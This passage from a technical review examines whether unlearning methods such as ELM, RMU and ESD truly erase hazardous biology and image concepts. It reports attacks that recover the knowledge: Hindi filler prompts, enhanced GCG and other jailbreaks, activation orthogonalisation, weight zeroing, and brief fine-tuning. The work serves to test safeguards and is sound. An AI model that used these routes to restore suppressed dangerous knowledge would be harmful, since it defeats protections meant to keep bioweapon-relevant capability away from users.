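| Zephyr-7B | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 | 47% |
| Llama3-8B | 34.5 | 40.8 | 34.3 | 59.2 | 67% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 33.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 | 54% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, second version | 32.5 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 57% |

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so sampling error is only about 1.4 points, and the Hindi filler helped on every model.

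The Hindi filler barely changed RMU's scores. On Zephyr, RMU scored 30.7% on plain questions and 30.1% with the filler, and the two Llama 3 versions moved by less than a point. None of the other six methods gained as much as four points. Some of them had also lost a good deal of general knowledge, which may explain part of their resistance. On a 100-question version of MMLU, the model edited with RepNoise scored 37%, while ELM on the same base model scored 58%.

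The Hindi filler is good evidence that the knowledge survived, because it could hardly have supplied the answers. It is placeholder text of the kind designers use to fill a page, it contains no biology, and the same unoptimised passage preceded all 1,273 questions. An optimised soft token, by contrast, can make a model produce text it never learned. Random text had a similar effect on ESD, but with up to 40 tries per prompt, whereas the Hindi filler needed one.

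The size of the recovery is less certain. The unedited Zephyr scored 66.5% without the filler. If the filler also lowers that model's score, the true ceiling is lower and ELM's recovered fraction is higher. On the other hand, some WMDP questions may need only general biology, so part of the recovered score could reflect ordinary knowledge that ELM had suppressed along with the dangerous material.

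### Why Hindi?

Jang and colleagues don't know why the Hindi filler works so much better than the others. They suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens might disrupt the suppression.

Length is one possible explanation. ELM's training passages were at most 700 characters long. Models with a mostly English vocabulary tend to split Hindi script into many more tokens than English text of the same length, so the Hindi filler may push the question well beyond the positions that ELM's training covered. English filler with the same number of tokens would test this. The order of the scores on Zephyr fits the length explanation, but on the other four models English filler scored higher than Latin (only marginally on Mistral), even though Latin probably takes more tokens.

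Asking questions in another language does not seem to bring out the erased knowledge. The erased Zephyr scored 29.3% on questions translated into Hindi. This is weak evidence, because the unedited Zephyr might also do badly on virology in Hindi. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that they evaluated ELM only on knowledge expressed in English.

Not every preamble works, either. Jang and colleagues put five other WMDP questions before the test question and recovered nothing from ELM or RMU. A preamble about biology keeps the model on the erased subject instead of leading it away, as filler text does.

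Other ways of suppressing knowledge also depend on context. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained Zephyr to refuse dangerous biology questions, using the markers that chat programs put around a user's message. One version scored 28.7% on WMDP biology with those markers and 46.8% without them, so the training suppressed answers mainly when prompts had the format used in training.

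### What a probe at chance can tell

Jang and colleagues also trained probes on each layer. With the Hindi filler in front, the probes could decode the right answers from the ELM model's activations, but they still extracted nothing useful from the RMU model's.

At the last layer, this result follows almost automatically from the output scores, because the model calculates its scores for A, B, C and D from the final activations in a nearly linear step. If the model picks the right letter more than half the time, a linear probe should be able to do so too. The comparison between inputs is more informative. With the same weights, a probe could not read the answer from the activations for a plain question, but it could when Hindi text came before the same question.

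A probe's result therefore depends on both the model and the input. As the ELM paper's probes indicated, the activations for plain questions probably did not contain the answers in a linearly readable form. Concluding that the weights don't contain them either requires assuming that the model retrieves what it knows whenever the subject comes up. Suppression can work by preventing that retrieval, so we would expect a probe to score at chance whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed.

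ELM's design is another reason to doubt that it fully removes knowledge. On Zephyr, it changes only layers 4 to 7 out of 32. The other 28 layers keep their original weights, so any facts stored there remain, and the edited layers can only make them harder to reach.

A positive result is easier to interpret. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that a successful linear probe gives a lower bound on what the activations carry, provided one compares its accuracy with a suitable baseline. This probing study examines four erasure methods, including RMU but not ELM, and finds that they change the model's output but leave an internal signature of memorised text in place. Probes for WMDP answers, however, detect almost nothing under RMU, so what a probe reveals also depends on what it tests for.

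### Why a long search can fail where filler succeeds

The position of the added text may matter a great deal. In Zephyr, Mistral and Llama, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix can therefore affect only what happens after ELM's edited layers process the question, while filler text before the question can also change how they process it.

In the ELM tests, GCG also had a harder goal than the filler, which only had to help the model choose among four letters. GCG had to make the model begin a helpful free-text answer, and ELM's fluency training had taught the model to change the subject in that situation. GCG also works in small steps, swapping tokens in a 20-token string, whereas the filler changes the whole context at once. If most nearby suffixes leave the suppression fully in place, the search has little information about which swaps would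 help.

For RMU, there is a more specific explanation. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that the method spoils the gradients that GCG needs. RMU trains the model so that, for dangerous text, the activations at a chosen layer approach a fixed random vector:

h = c·u + e

where u is a random direction chosen before training, c sets its length and e is a small error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the tokens are. The attacker's loss depends on the tokens only through e, so as e shrinks, the gradient approaches zero. GCG's ranking of token swaps becomes little better than random, even if some swaps would work.

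This argument is theoretical and assumes that RMU comes very close to its target. Dang and colleagues support it with an earlier report that GCG had failed against RMU, rather than by measuring the gradients.

Łucki and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the attack. They warn that the noise RMU adds to activations makes standard GCG look weaker than it should. Their enhanced GCG puts the adversarial text before the question, so that the model is less likely to detect the dangerous subject. It also adjusts the text to make the edited model's activations resemble the original model's, and gives more weight to early tokens. They optimised the text on six questions and tested it on the whole benchmark. RMU's score rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, a recovered fraction of 70%. A suitable input therefore existed, but standard GCG failed to find it because of how it searched.

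The explanation for RMU's resistance to GCG doesn't directly apply to ELM, because ELM sets a target for the next-token probabilities rather than pushing the activations towards a fixed vector. ELM's activations also return to normal size in the middle layers, which makes a persistent disturbance like RMU's unlikely.

ELM's high η can put nearly all the probability on a single token, but this doesn't seem to be another explanation, because being very confident in the wrong token doesn't remove the gradient at the output. For the loss that GCG minimises, the gradient with respect to a token's output score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the target token. When the target token has near-zero probability, its gradient is close to −1, which is about as strong as it can be.

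The signal could still fade further back in the network. If ELM's edited layers turn all text about pathogens into much the same internal state, small changes to the prompt would barely affect the later layers, as with RMU. Measuring the gradients on an ELM model with the adversarial text before and then after the question would help to settle this. Either way, ELM's resistance to GCG is poor evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a much simpler change to the input succeeded.

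### Stronger prompt attacks in 2026

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested ELM, RMU and three other methods against several jailbreaks and reported the highest score that any jailbreak reached. The jailbreaks were enhanced GCG, Crescendo and Dialogue Injection Attack. In the last two, one language model refines the prompts and another judges the results. The researchers also tried PAIR but dropped it because its prompts often leaked clues or partial answers, so it could have supplied the knowledge it was meant to recover.

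| Model and method, biology | Unedited | After erasure | Best jailbreak | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 65.9 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 70% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 65.9 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 14% |
| Llama3-8B, ELM | 69.1 | 33.2 | 49.1 | 44% |
| Llama3-8B, RMU | 69.1 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 7% |

On Zephyr, the best jailbreak recovered about as much from ELM as the Hindi filler had, and on Llama3-8B it recovered less. In these experiments, then, a fixed passage did at least as well as methods that need many rounds of optimisation. The attacks in Che and colleagues' benchmark did worse still, and the best of five input attacks raised ELM's score only from 24% to 38%.

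On cybersecurity questions, the best jailbreak raised the score of the ELM-edited Zephyr from 29.3% to 34.9% and that of the ELM-edited Llama3-8B from 30.2% to 32.8%. The unedited models score only 41.8% and 44.4%, so there was much less to recover.

Diamant and colleagues probably overstate RMU's strength when they conclude that it is far more robust than the other methods. Łucki and colleagues had already raised an RMU version of Zephyr to 53.9% with enhanced GCG, an attack that Diamant and colleagues also used. Either the two models differed in some important way or Diamant and colleagues' version of the attack was weaker. RMU also lowered Llama3-8B's MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, and a model that has lost so much general ability has less knowledge for an attacker to recover.

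The same study tested safe questions close to the erased subject. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 of them for biology, and the unedited Zephyr answered 98% correctly. Its score fell to 28% after ELM and 47% after RMU. ELM evidently affects a broad area of biology, as one would expect if it detected the topic rather than removed particular dangerous facts. However, an edit that destroyed knowledge indiscriminately would also produce low scores. Human experts also checked only the cybersecurity questions, not the biology ones.

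### Reading and changing the activations

Someone with a copy of the model can work on its activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. Łucki and colleagues did this with three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They made the second with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability that a model gives to unwanted answers. For comparison with ordinary safety training, they made the third with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer refusals over answers. They did not test ELM.

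The simplest method was the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer straight into the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. If A already scores highest among the four answer letters, the model has in effect chosen A by that layer. In the unedited Zephyr, the right answers become readable at about layer 19, well after the layers that RMU and ELM change.

The other method, orthogonalisation, changes the activations during generation. Łucki and colleagues ran the original and edited models on the same questions about the erased subject. At each layer, they averaged the activations of each model and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction r, scaled to length 1, that represents what the edit typically adds. They then removed that component from every activation vector h:

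h_new = h − (h·r) r

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), for example, the new vector is (0, 4).

| Biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Orthogonalisation | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The unedited model scores 64.4%, so orthogonalisation completely reversed RMU, and it barely changed general knowledge. The logit lens found almost nothing in the same RMU model, so, like probes of ELM, it could lead someone to conclude that knowledge was gone when it was still in the weights. Hindi filler therefore has no effect on RMU because it doesn't turn the suppression off. Jang and colleagues suggest that RMU might remove the knowledge instead, but orthogonalisation recovered it.

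Orthogonalisation is also unlikely to have taught the model anything, because it removes the same component whatever the question is and adds nothing specific to any answer. Łucki and colleagues used the original model to find the direction, but the attack also works without it. When they instead compared the edited model's activations on dangerous questions with those on ordinary text, removing the resulting directions still raised RMU's score to between 52.5% and 54.6%. With the original model's help, removing the direction at layer 7 alone raised it to 56.7%.

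NPO resisted recovery better, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it erases knowledge more deeply. But NPO had already lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and orthogonalisation lowered it further, to 45.6%, so general damage to the model may partly explain why less knowledge was recovered.

They also recovered knowledge by zeroing a small share of the weights, chosen because they mattered when the edited model processed dangerous text but not when it answered general questions. Removing 0.9% of the weights raised RMU's score to 54.0%, and removing 2.0% raised NPO's to 40.4%. Removing weights is very unlikely to add knowledge of virology, so these weights must have been suppressing knowledge the model still had.

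Adversarial text can raise a model's multiple-choice score without making the model usable again. With the best adversarial text in front of the question, the RMU model often picked the right letter but still couldn't hold a conversation. Other adversarial texts made it fluent again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Is the knowledge hidden behind refusal?

Erasure and refusal seem to be separate mechanisms in a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model edited with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. Ordinary safety training leaves a direction in the activations that controls refusal. In a 2026 test, removing that direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve its biology score, as it should have if erasure worked through the same mechanism. Removing the direction that separated the edited model from the original on the erased subject raised the score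 from 34.3% to 57.9%.

The test was inconclusive for five other edited models, including RMU and NPO but not ELM. In some, no direction cleanly controlled refusal, and others produced such poor text that their refusals were hard to measure. ELM would be worth testing because its training includes a stock reply that calls the topic harmful. Its tendency to change the subject might share a mechanism with refusal, even if its loss of knowledge does not.

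In small samples from the RMU and ILU-RMU models, only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The figure was only 60% to 63% for questions that these models had answered correctly all along, so they reasoned poorly in general.

None of these experiments removed a direction from an ELM model, but ELM's design suggests that doing so could work. Each of ELM's corrections has rank 4, so it can change its matrix's output in only four directions, whatever the input. Someone with the adapter could identify and remove those directions, but could just as easily delete the adapter. An attacker with only the merged weights would have to estimate the directions from activations, as Łucki and colleagues did without the original model. Later nonlinear steps may also spread the corrections' effects, so recovery might be incomplete. Che and colleagues attacked ELM's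 internal states differently, by optimising disturbances to its embeddings and activations.

### Pasting activations into the original model

An edit can shift activations into a form that fixed methods such as probes and the logit lens can no longer decode, even though the rest of the network could still use them. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tries to get around this weakness by using the original model to read the activations.

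Their method needs three models: the original, the edited one, and one that never saw the facts. All three process the same sentence. At one layer, the researchers replace the original model's activations with those of the never-trained model and measure how far the log probability of the right answer falls. They then do the same with the edited model's activations and divide:

erased share = fall with the edited model / fall with the never-trained model

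If the never-trained model's activations lower the log probability by 2.0 and the edited model's lower it by 0.5, the erased share at that layer is 25%. The final score is an average over the layers, with more weight on those where the never-trained model's activations cause a larger drop.

Llama models of three sizes that had never seen half of the facts scored between 0.46 and 0.50, close to the ideal 0.5. The method also distinguished 30 models trained on the facts from 30 that weren't. Given one model of each kind, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit lens.

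Lee and colleagues applied the method to 150 models edited with eight erasure methods, including RMU but not ELM, and found surviving knowledge that purely observational methods had missed. All these models had been trained on the TOFU facts about invented authors and then edited to forget them. A model never trained on those facts is easy to make, but applying the method to WMDP would require a model trained from scratch without the dangerous biology.

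Even with such a model, the method could miss what the Hindi filler revealed. If ELM's early layers stop a plain question from triggering retrieval, the later layers' activations won't contain the answer, and pasting them into the original model will make the knowledge look erased. Lee and colleagues' scores varied with the type of prompt, so a test of ELM would need to include both plain questions and questions preceded by unrelated text.

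## How little further training undoes the erasure?

Anyone who has an erased model's weights can train them further, and a few minutes on one graphics card are often enough to bring the concept back. At each training step, the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Erasing a concept with ESD normally takes a thousand steps, and an attack has undone most of the edit in a hundred. In language models, a single step has reversed more than half of some erasures.

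As with other attacks, if the attacker's data could have taught the model the erased concept, success is not good evidence that the knowledge survived. Pictures of the concept could have taught it, but other people's faces or a few pages of harmless biology are much less likely to have done so.

### Retraining image models on the erased concept

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to restore Van Gogh's style to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after each of six methods had erased it. They had the unedited model produce 2,000 captioned pictures in his style. They then froze each erased model and trained small rank-4 adapters in its attention layers on these pictures for 100 steps, with one picture per step. Their test was lenient, counting a picture as a Van Gogh if a classifier ranked him among the ten most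 likely artists.

All of the unedited model's pictures passed this test, compared with 10% of the ESD model's. After 100 steps, the pass rates for ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and two other methods ranged from 81.5% to 98.5%. The recovered fraction for ESD is therefore at least 79%. The UCE result is weaker evidence of recovery, because 56.5% of its pictures already passed before the attack.

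The sixth method in the test, CeFlune, is Li and colleagues' own. It builds its training target by guidance, as ESD does, but changes only a few of the network's linear layers. Five attacks that don't change the model's weights had an average success rate of 24% against CeFlune, compared with 53% against ESD. Retraining undid the erasure completely, raising the share of pictures in Van Gogh's style from 1% to 93.5% after 50 steps and 100% after 100. Resistance to such attacks evidently doesn't carry over to retraining. Li and colleagues suggest that easy restoration could be useful if a developer later no longer needs the erasure.

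The experiment lacks a control model that never learned Van Gogh's style, and a hundred pictures might be enough to teach it to one. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, provides a partial control. The same 100 steps raised its rate only from 8% to 27.5%, so the attack doesn't force the style into every model. But AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, which the adapters didn't change, so the captions may have reached the denoising network garbled.

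### DreamBooth and a reversed ESD

*Erased or Dormant?* compares two ways of retraining models edited with ESD and UCE. The DreamBooth attack trains the denoising network for 500 steps on pictures of the erased object, paired with a rare word in place of the object's name. Pictures of a broader class keep the model from overfitting to those few examples. The other attack reverses ESD's training and runs for about 200 steps. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, restoring the ability to generate cassette players took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD.

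| Average accuracy over ten objects | Unedited | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

DreamBooth recovered 62% of what ESD had removed and 74% of what UCE had removed. The results for single objects suggest that these figures reflect how well DreamBooth works as much as what the models retained. UCE had hardly erased golf balls. Accuracy on them was still 68.5%, and DreamBooth lowered it to 15%. For chain saws, DreamBooth raised accuracy from zero to 98.5%, above the unedited model's 77.3%.

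For styles, much of the apparent recovery clearly came from the attack's own training. The average CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and a description of the style was 0.219 for the unedited model, 0.093 after ESD erasure and 0.666 after DreamBooth. For Caravaggio, it reached 0.971 after DreamBooth. CLIP similarities between a picture and a text are rarely near that high, so the scoring may also be flawed.

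The reversed ESD attack trains the model towards

target = ε(x, c*, t) + γ [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

where c is the erased prompt, c* a broader one (such as a building, for churches) and γ the strength. It matters which model supplies the predictions in the bracket. In the earlier numerical example, the unedited model's bracket is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which points towards the concept. In a model that had met ESD's target exactly, it would be −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, and the attack would push the concept further away. The predictions almost certainly come from the unedited model, then, as the paper's notation suggests, although one passage credits the erased model with them. In that case the attack copies the old behaviour back from a model that never lost it. The 77% it reached shows that the edit is easy to reverse for someone who holds the original, but not that the erased weights still contained the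 objects.

### ELM's own retraining test

For text, Gandikota and colleagues retrained an ELM model on the corpus they had used to erase the knowledge. Its scores before the attack match those of their erased Zephyr-7B. The biology score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering 36% of what erasure had removed from the original 64.4%. The cybersecurity score rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%, recovering 13% of the loss. They concluded that retraining can bring erased knowledge back but that ELM makes this harder. They reported neither the number of steps nor the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, so it is hard to judge how strong the attack was.

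### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues, including ELM's lead author Rohit Gandikota, ran a much larger test. They used eight methods to erase hazardous biology from Llama3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from each method as training progressed. With one more public model, they had 65 models to attack.

Five of the attacks changed only the input. Three searched automatically for adversarial tokens (GCG, BEAST and the older AutoPrompt), one used a language model to propose the added text, and one added a short introduction written by hand. Each attack had to use the same added text for every question, which kept it from giving the answer to any particular one.

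The other six attacks tampered with the model:

- Two optimised small disturbances, one to the embedded prompt and one to the activations at layer 5.
- One set the least important 15% of the weights to zero.
- One trained an adapter on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
- Two trained on biology papers, one through an adapter and the other by changing all the weights.

To choose which version of each method to report, they calculated

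unlearning score = (fall in WMDP score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP score − 25%)

General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams and a test of longer answers. A perfect edit scores 1. ELM lowered the biology score by 46 points and general ability by 3.25, so it scores (46 − 3.25) / 45, or 0.95. Only Representation Rerouting, which redirects the activations that the subject produces, scored higher, at 0.96.

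The table shows the results on WMDP biology. For the recovered fractions, full recovery means a score of 71%, which is the unedited model's score under the same kind of attack.

| Method | After erasure | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered fraction, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 70 | 75 | 71 | |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 91% |
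| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 89% |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 86% |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 83% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 82% |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 69% |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% |

ELM had the lowest score after erasure and the highest after tampering, and it was the only method that the attacks reversed completely. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, was the only method that resisted the attacks, but it had badly damaged the model. On the test of longer answers, the model edited with TAR scored 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the unedited model.

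The best input attack recovered only about 27% of ELM's loss, with the unedited model's 75% as the ceiling. Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler did better on the same model, at 54.7%, but tampering reached 71%.

Fine-tuning also gave a good upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would do across the whole benchmark. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues put fine-tuning at 16 runs of the model or fewer, while GCG needed at least 5,120 to find its text.

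Che and colleagues state that every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine runs in their list of settings used 400 examples and took 25 or 50 steps. The main results give only the best attack on each method, so ELM's full recovery may have needed one of these longer runs. Even then the attack was small, because 400 passages of at most 512 tokens come to at most about 205,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

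### Why did ELM's own test recover so much less?

Further training recovered 36% of the lost biology score in one of the two tests of ELM and all of it in the other. The tests differed in the base model, the erasure and the attack.

The base model is an unlikely cause. If erasure were harder to undo on Zephyr than on Llama 3, other attacks should also recover less on Zephyr, but the Hindi filler and the best jailbreak both recovered more from ELM on Zephyr than on Llama 3.

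The erasures also differed. Che and colleagues gave ELM's adapter a rank of 64 instead of 4 and trained it on 1,600 passages, which were fewer but longer than the 5,000 in the ELM paper. Their version seems to have erased more, since Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 24% after it and 32.2% after Gandikota and colleagues' version. The full recovery therefore doesn't appear to be due to a weaker erasure, though the larger adapter may have made a change that was easier to reverse.

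The choice of training data doesn't explain the gap either. Gandikota and colleagues attacked ELM with the same corpus it had been trained on, which should be the most direct way to restore the erased knowledge. Che and colleagues used passages from the same kind of corpus in some runs and harmless biology text in others.

The last possible cause, and the most likely, is how the attack was tuned. Gandikota and colleagues reported one result. Che and colleagues tried nine combinations of data, learning rate and number of steps, some training an adapter and others all the weights, and kept the best. Too low a learning rate leaves the model only partly recovered, and too high a rate damages it, so a single untuned run can easily fall short. Luck in picking the best of nine can't explain a gap this large, because sampling error on more than a thousand questions is only about 1.3 points. Running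 the same nine attacks on Bau Lab's public Zephyr model would show whether tuning explains the whole gap.

### Other people's faces

Suriyakumar and colleagues took image models from which concepts had been erased and trained them further on pictures that did not show those concepts. In the celebrity test described earlier, they trained for 1,000 steps on pictures of ten people who were not among the 100 erased. In the object test, they erased cars, ships and birds and trained on 40 pictures of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. In the character test, they erased Iron Man and trained on pictures of nine other characters, including Gandalf and Daffy Duck.

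| Method | Celebrities, before → after training | Objects, before → after | Iron Man, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 |

SDD is similar to ESD and trains the model to treat the concept's prompt like an empty one. Further training reversed ESD almost entirely for both celebrities and objects. The detector recognises more than 99% of the celebrity pictures from the unedited model, so the recovered fraction for faces is about 95%. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, with ESD's celebrity score rising from 29.1% to 92.9%.

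Although objects often share parts, trout and roses have almost nothing in common with ships, so the object result is strong evidence that the ships came from the weights.

Iron Man hardly came back after erasure with ESD, probably in part because he was the only character erased. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used ESD to erase more celebrities or more objects, the erased concepts returned much more strongly. The other six methods in the study showed no such trend. Erasing a hundred people presumably changes weights that all portraits share, so training on any portraits moves those weights back toward their original values. Erasing one character would leave less damage that training on unrelated pictures could reverse.

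The character scores also move in steps of about a thirtieth, so 10% may mean three pictures out of 30. A later passage in the paper describes the return as very high for both Iron Man and a single celebrity. That doesn't fit a score of 10%, and it would weaken the explanation based on number.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also used those two tasks to compare ESD models with different weights edited. Editing the cross-attention weights best prevented the concept from returning, and editing all the weights added little further protection. Lu and colleagues found the reverse for objects under attacks that leave the weights fixed, with ESD-x easier to undo than ESD-u. A developer who expects both kinds of attack therefore can't choose the safer variant from either result alone.

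Attacks much shorter than a thousand steps can also work. With MACE, which combines calculated edits with adapter training, 20 steps of further training on 250 pictures began to bring back some of the ten erased celebrities.

### Why UCE held in one test and failed in another

UCE's erasure barely weakened in any of these tests, yet Li and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style to a UCE model in 100 training steps. Most of this difference comes from the training data.

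UCE maps an erased name to something generic, so that an actor's name, for instance, has the effect of "a celebrity". Training on a caption about Elizabeth Taylor does not push the model to change how it handles Andrew Garfield's name. But training on two thousand captions about Van Gogh, each paired with a picture in his style, pushes the model to restore the link that UCE cut. ESD erases a concept through many small steps that also affect neighbouring prompts, and training on those prompts can reverse these steps.

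Suriyakumar and colleagues checked whether UCE's erasure had survived only because their adapter missed the edited weights. The erasure also survived when they retrained all the cross-attention weights or the whole network, with the erased celebrities still appearing in less than 1% of pictures.

The DreamBooth results fit the same explanation. Training on pictures of the erased objects raised UCE's average from 11.2% to 58.3%, and because DreamBooth attaches those pictures to a new word, it doesn't need to repair the old name. Concept Inversion had bypassed UCE in much the same way without retraining. UCE does resist training on other people's faces, but it seems to do this more by protecting the erased name than by removing the face.

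Other differences between the tests may contribute. One test involved a style and the other a face. The UCE model also still produced more than half of its pictures in a recognisable Van Gogh style before Li and colleagues began, so they had less to restore. Nobody has trained one UCE model first on other artists and then on Van Gogh, which would separate the effect of the data from these other differences.

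### Harmless biology

In Che and colleagues' benchmark, a single update to all the weights, using 64 passages of non-hazardous biology of at most 512 tokens each, raised the WMDP biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight erasure methods. For any of these methods, 25 points is over half of what the erasure had removed.

Those passages contain at most about 33,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words. They could hardly have taught a model the answers to a thousand specialist questions, and one small update is a poor way to memorise them. Some of the gain may come from ordinary biology that the erasure had suppressed along with the hazardous material, since WMDP questions draw on both, but the weights would still have kept that knowledge.

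Training on harmless biology text probably undoes the erasure so well because erasure also impairs the model on harmless biology, as Diamant and colleagues' safe questions showed for ELM. An erased model is therefore unusually bad at predicting ordinary biology text, and the quickest way for training to improve it is to reverse the edit, even though the training data contains no dangerous passages.

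Deeb and Roger had found the same weakness with a stricter design. They recovered most of a set of erased facts by retraining on other facts that gave no clue to them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used less strictly controlled material that an attacker could find more easily. They chose 15 WMDP questions, looked up public articles on the same subjects and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, making sure that none directly answered a test question. After training the erased Zephyr on these paragraphs, they asked it 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies.

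| Erasure method | Unedited | After erasure | After relearning | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

These fractions may overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned. The grader scored replies on their relevance to the question, and the erased models often wrote gibberish. Training on clean prose would make a model fluent again, and a fluent reply that stays on the subject could score well even if its facts were wrong. Adding a multiple-choice test would help separate recovered knowledge from recovered fluency.

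Two other tests by Hu and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure whether the model produces a specific name or title that was left out of the retraining data. In the first, they erased facts about the invented authors in TOFU from a small model, Phi-1.5, then retrained it on facts that omitted one of an author's books. When the erasure had been light, the model recovered the missing title in over 70% of cases. In the second, they erased the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B and retrained it on excerpts with every sentence about Hermione Granger removed, and the model produced her name again.

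Nobody could guess the title of an invented author's book, so the first test is good evidence that the title had survived. But longer erasure made recovery harder, and on TOFU the success rate fell again after about 40 relearning steps. The model had also learned about the invented authors only through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that erasure can affect such knowledge differently from knowledge learned in the original training. None of these tests included ELM, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

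### Does unrelated data work too?

If unrelated training could undo an erasure, a user might do so by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. This risk looks real for ESD. Suriyakumar and colleagues used ESD to erase violence, hate, harassment and self-harm together, then trained the models on pictures made from prompts that had never produced anything inappropriate. The share of inappropriate pictures rose from 54.7% to 84.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 15.5% to 78.0% on version 2.1. Before erasure, the test prompts had produced such pictures at least 70% of the time, so little of the edit can have remained after the training.

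The evidence on language models conflicts. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, took models edited with RMU and another method, trained them further on general web text, and restored almost all of the lost performance. A January 2026 study of RMU and similar methods found that training on irrelevant data did not bring the knowledge back.

One possible explanation is that the two studies use "unrelated" differently. General web text includes some medicine and biology, while strictly unrelated data would not. If a single step on 64 biology passages can reverse much of an erasure, a small share of such text in a larger training set could help undo it.

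The effect of further training may also depend on which text the erasure protected. Most methods train the model to keep its old predictions on some harmless collection. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, this collection was WikiText, which they also used for their unrelated fine-tuning attack. If a model still predicts a text about as well as it did before the edit, reversing the edit would barely reduce the loss when the model is fine-tuned on that text. Consistent with this, the success of WikiText training across the 65 models correlated with that of simple prompt attacks such as BEAST, and followed a different pattern from training on biology. WikiText training may weaken the suppression in places, much as a change of context does, without reversing the edit.

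The amount of training could also explain both results. Łucki and colleagues partly undid RMU by zeroing fewer than 1% of the weights, so the mechanism that hides the knowledge can be fragile. A long run or a high learning rate might break it whatever the text is about, while a shorter run at a lower learning rate would leave it in place. Repeating the web-text experiment with all biology filtered out, at several learning rates, would show which explanation is right. The experiment should include ELM, since only the WikiText attack covered it among these language-model tests with unrelated data.

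## Does the weakness come from the guidance target, the type of model, or erasing after training?

ESD and ELM both use guidance to build their target, and both edit a model that has already learned the concept. Either fact could explain why attacks bring the concept back, and so could some property of diffusion models or language models. A clean test would vary these factors one at a time. Without such a test, we can still roughly separate the factors by comparing other erasure methods and types of model that combine them differently.

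### What the targets leave open

ESD's loss covers one prompt, and ELM's covers two collections of text and some continuations. Neither loss depends on the model's behaviour on other inputs, so a model could satisfy either one by detecting the training inputs, changing its output for those and otherwise behaving as before. ELM's retain loss encourages this, because it penalises every departure from the original predictions on harmless text.

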